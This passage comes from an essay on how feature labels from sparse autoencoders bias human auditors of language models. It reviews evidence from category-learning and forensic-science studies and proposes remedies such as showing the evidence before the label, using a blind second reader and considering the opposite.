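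Human accuracy averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model, and rose to 78% when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven, which suggests that the texts for the low-scoring features had no pattern a person could see. The judges were the researchers themselves, so people with less experience might do worse. But two judges largely agreed on which of 40 features were easy, with a correlation of 0.87.

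Finding the intruder passage shows that an auditor can see a pattern, but not that they interpret it correctly or know whether it is a safety concern. Two auditors could both find the intruder among the passages for entry 20417 while one thinks the pattern is tact and the other thinks it is lying.

The study in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) was closer to an audit. Five PhD students had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic, using a tool called SAEfarer. The tool identifies features by number, without verbal labels, and shows texts that activate them. It can also rank features by their association with a particular mistake, such as classifying science articles as business, so people can find relevant features without searching for words.

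The students generally liked the tool, but several asked to see whole articles, because the short extracts didn't always show what a feature meant or whether the model had made a mistake. Three of the five wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them. The pilot had no comparison group with labels, so it doesn't show whether the students were less biased without them.

### What people lose without names

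Even a meaningless name might help people learn a category. In *Language is not Just for Talking* (2007), Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland asked people to learn which invented aliens to approach and which to avoid. All participants found out whether each choice was right, and some then also received a nonsense name for that type of alien. The names gave no extra information about which type an alien was, but the participants who received them learned the categories faster. In a second experiment, learning a non-verbal association with each type did not help.

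*Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher et al., 2026) reports an online replication of the second experiment that did not reproduce this result. People who received spoken or written labels learned no faster than people who received no labels or a non-verbal cue. FORRT lists this as the only recorded replication. One failure doesn't prove that the original effect was false, but it is a reason not to treat faster learning as a settled benefit of feature labels.

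The benefit of a label may also depend on the category. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computational model in which a label leads people to expect a certain kind of category. The label speeds up learning if that expectation is right and slows it down if it is wrong. A single name could therefore hinder an auditor trying to understand a feature with several unrelated meanings.

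The practical case for names is stronger. Auditors can easily confuse 20417 with 20471, and somebody comparing six features would have to remember six numbers. Searching by token only partly replaces searching by label, because a search for "secret" would miss the passage about the press officer who declines to comment. Numbers are also specific to one dictionary, so teams using different dictionaries would have to check that they meant the same feature before discussing "20417".

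Shared names can help people think alike as well as talk to each other. In *Mind Melds*, people's ideas of categories became more similar when they had learned the same nonsense labels, even though they never used the labels to communicate. That would make discussion easier, but it also means that when two auditors have read the same label, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

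Names can also make details harder to remember. Lupyan reports in *Some Past and Present Projects* that calling a chair "chair" makes it harder for people to remember whether they have seen that particular chair before. Similarly, an auditor may remember that a feature was about secrecy but forget that the clearest example was a surprise party.

A coined name such as "infosuppression" would be easier to remember than a number, but it may not be neutral, as the invented diagnosis "Depathapy" showed. It may be better to keep familiar names for search and discussion but hide them while an auditor forms a first opinion.

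### Evidence before the label

Forensic scientists reduce this kind of bias with procedures called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners start with the evidence from the crime scene and only later see information about a suspect (Dror, 2025, *Biased and Biasing*). The FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of its mistaken fingerprint match in the Madrid bombing case, in which a review found circular reasoning.

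An expanded version also covers information that an examiner legitimately needs. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists three criteria for deciding what an examiner should see first: how likely the information is to bias the examiner, how objective it is and how relevant it is. For example, a handwriting expert should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Under the procedure in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, examiners also record their first findings and document any later changes.

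For entry 20417, a dashboard could work like this:

1. It shows the number and ten texts, which the software has drawn at random from the full range of activation strengths. The auditor writes a short description, such as "people declining to answer".
2. It shows five new passages, including near misses. The auditor predicts which of them activate the feature, then sees the results.
3. It shows what happened when the developer steered the feature.
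4. It reveals the label. The auditor can revise the description but must give a reason, and the dashboard keeps both versions.

If the auditor changes the description from "people declining to answer" to "people hiding the truth" after seeing the label "deception", a reviewer can see that the label prompted the change, rather than a new text. By making a prediction, the auditor may also discover that the first description was wrong.

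Interpretability research offers a little evidence for this order. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the only researcher who took labels too literally was also the only one who had read them before the texts. But only three people took part, and they were not randomly assigned to an order. The forensic procedures have a sensible rationale, but forensic examiners usually judge whether two samples match, not what one set of texts means.

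The method is also difficult to apply in some fields. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how investigators could use it at a crime scene. It is easier to apply in audits, because software can withhold a component's label until the auditor has entered a description.

The main drawback is the time the four steps take. If they take ten minutes per feature, an auditor would need 50 hours for 300 active features, but only an hour for the six that matter most to a decision. But if the auditor chooses those six by their labels, the bias has already affected the audit. The developer could instead choose them with a ranking like SAEfarer's, based on how closely each feature is associated with the model's mistakes.

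### A second reader and an opposite conclusion

A second person can check the first auditor's interpretation only if they have not seen it, so they should see neither the label nor the first auditor's verdict. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* points out that knowing an earlier decision can influence an examiner, and cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

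Kopf and colleagues used a blind reader of this kind to check their labels. One of the researchers labelled groups of texts for six features without seeing the language model's labels. For one neuron, both sets of labels mentioned US presidents, but the human labels also included "separation" and "encryption", while the model's included "recollection" and "personal experiences". Such a disagreement gives an overseer reason not to rely on either label alone, though it doesn't show which is right. A blind reader roughly doubles the human time for each feature, so this also makes most sense for the few features that could change a decision.

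An auditor working alone can try to "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why a first judgment might be wrong. An auditor who thinks entry 20417 detects deception would look for evidence against this and should find that 15 of the top 20 texts contain no lie.

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the technique on people who rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. Both effects were about 0.3 standard deviations and were significant only on one-sided tests. The technique made no significant difference to ratings of service. This evidence is weak, and the anchoring effects that the technique would have to counteract are larger, at around 0.8 standard deviations.

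Asking people to consider the opposite conclusion may reduce bias without improving their reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People may split the difference between the two conclusions, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer nearer the middle. Either would help an auditor whose first judgment was too extreme, but would make a correct judgment worse. If a feature does detect deception, an auditor whose confidence in that label falls from 90% to 70% has become less accurate. Asking for specific texts or tests that count against the label should reduce this risk, because the auditor can then weigh evidence as well as a general feeling of doubt.

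### Which remedies people have tried on models

| Remedy | Problem it targets | Who or what has tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss tests | Labels that are too broad | Language models as judges | Computing time |
| Discrimination scoring | Labels that fit many features | Nobody yet | About 32 times that of a detection score |
| Several names | Features with several meanings, and perhaps tone | Language models, and one researcher on six features | More to read |
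| Separate triggers and effects | False expectations about what a feature does | Mostly language models | More to read, and steering tests |
| Examples without labels | Any influence of the wording | Researchers on 56 features, and five PhD students | Time, and harder search and discussion |
| Evidence before the label | First impressions | Borrowed from forensic science | About ten minutes per feature in the example |
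| Blind second reader | One reader influencing another | Borrowed from forensic science, and one researcher on six features | A second person's time |
| Considering the opposite | Anchoring | People rating suppliers | Correct judgments may become less accurate |

SAEfarer's pilot is the only test here in which people other than the researchers explored a model through its features, and it did not measure bias.

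Showing that a remedy reduces the bias would take more people than showing that the bias exists, because researchers would have to measure the effect of tone both with and without the remedy. Even if hiding the label at first completely removed a 10-point effect of tone, detecting the improvement would take 385 auditors giving eight verdicts each, about four times as many verdicts as detecting the effect itself. If the remedy only halved the effect, researchers would need about four times that number of auditors.
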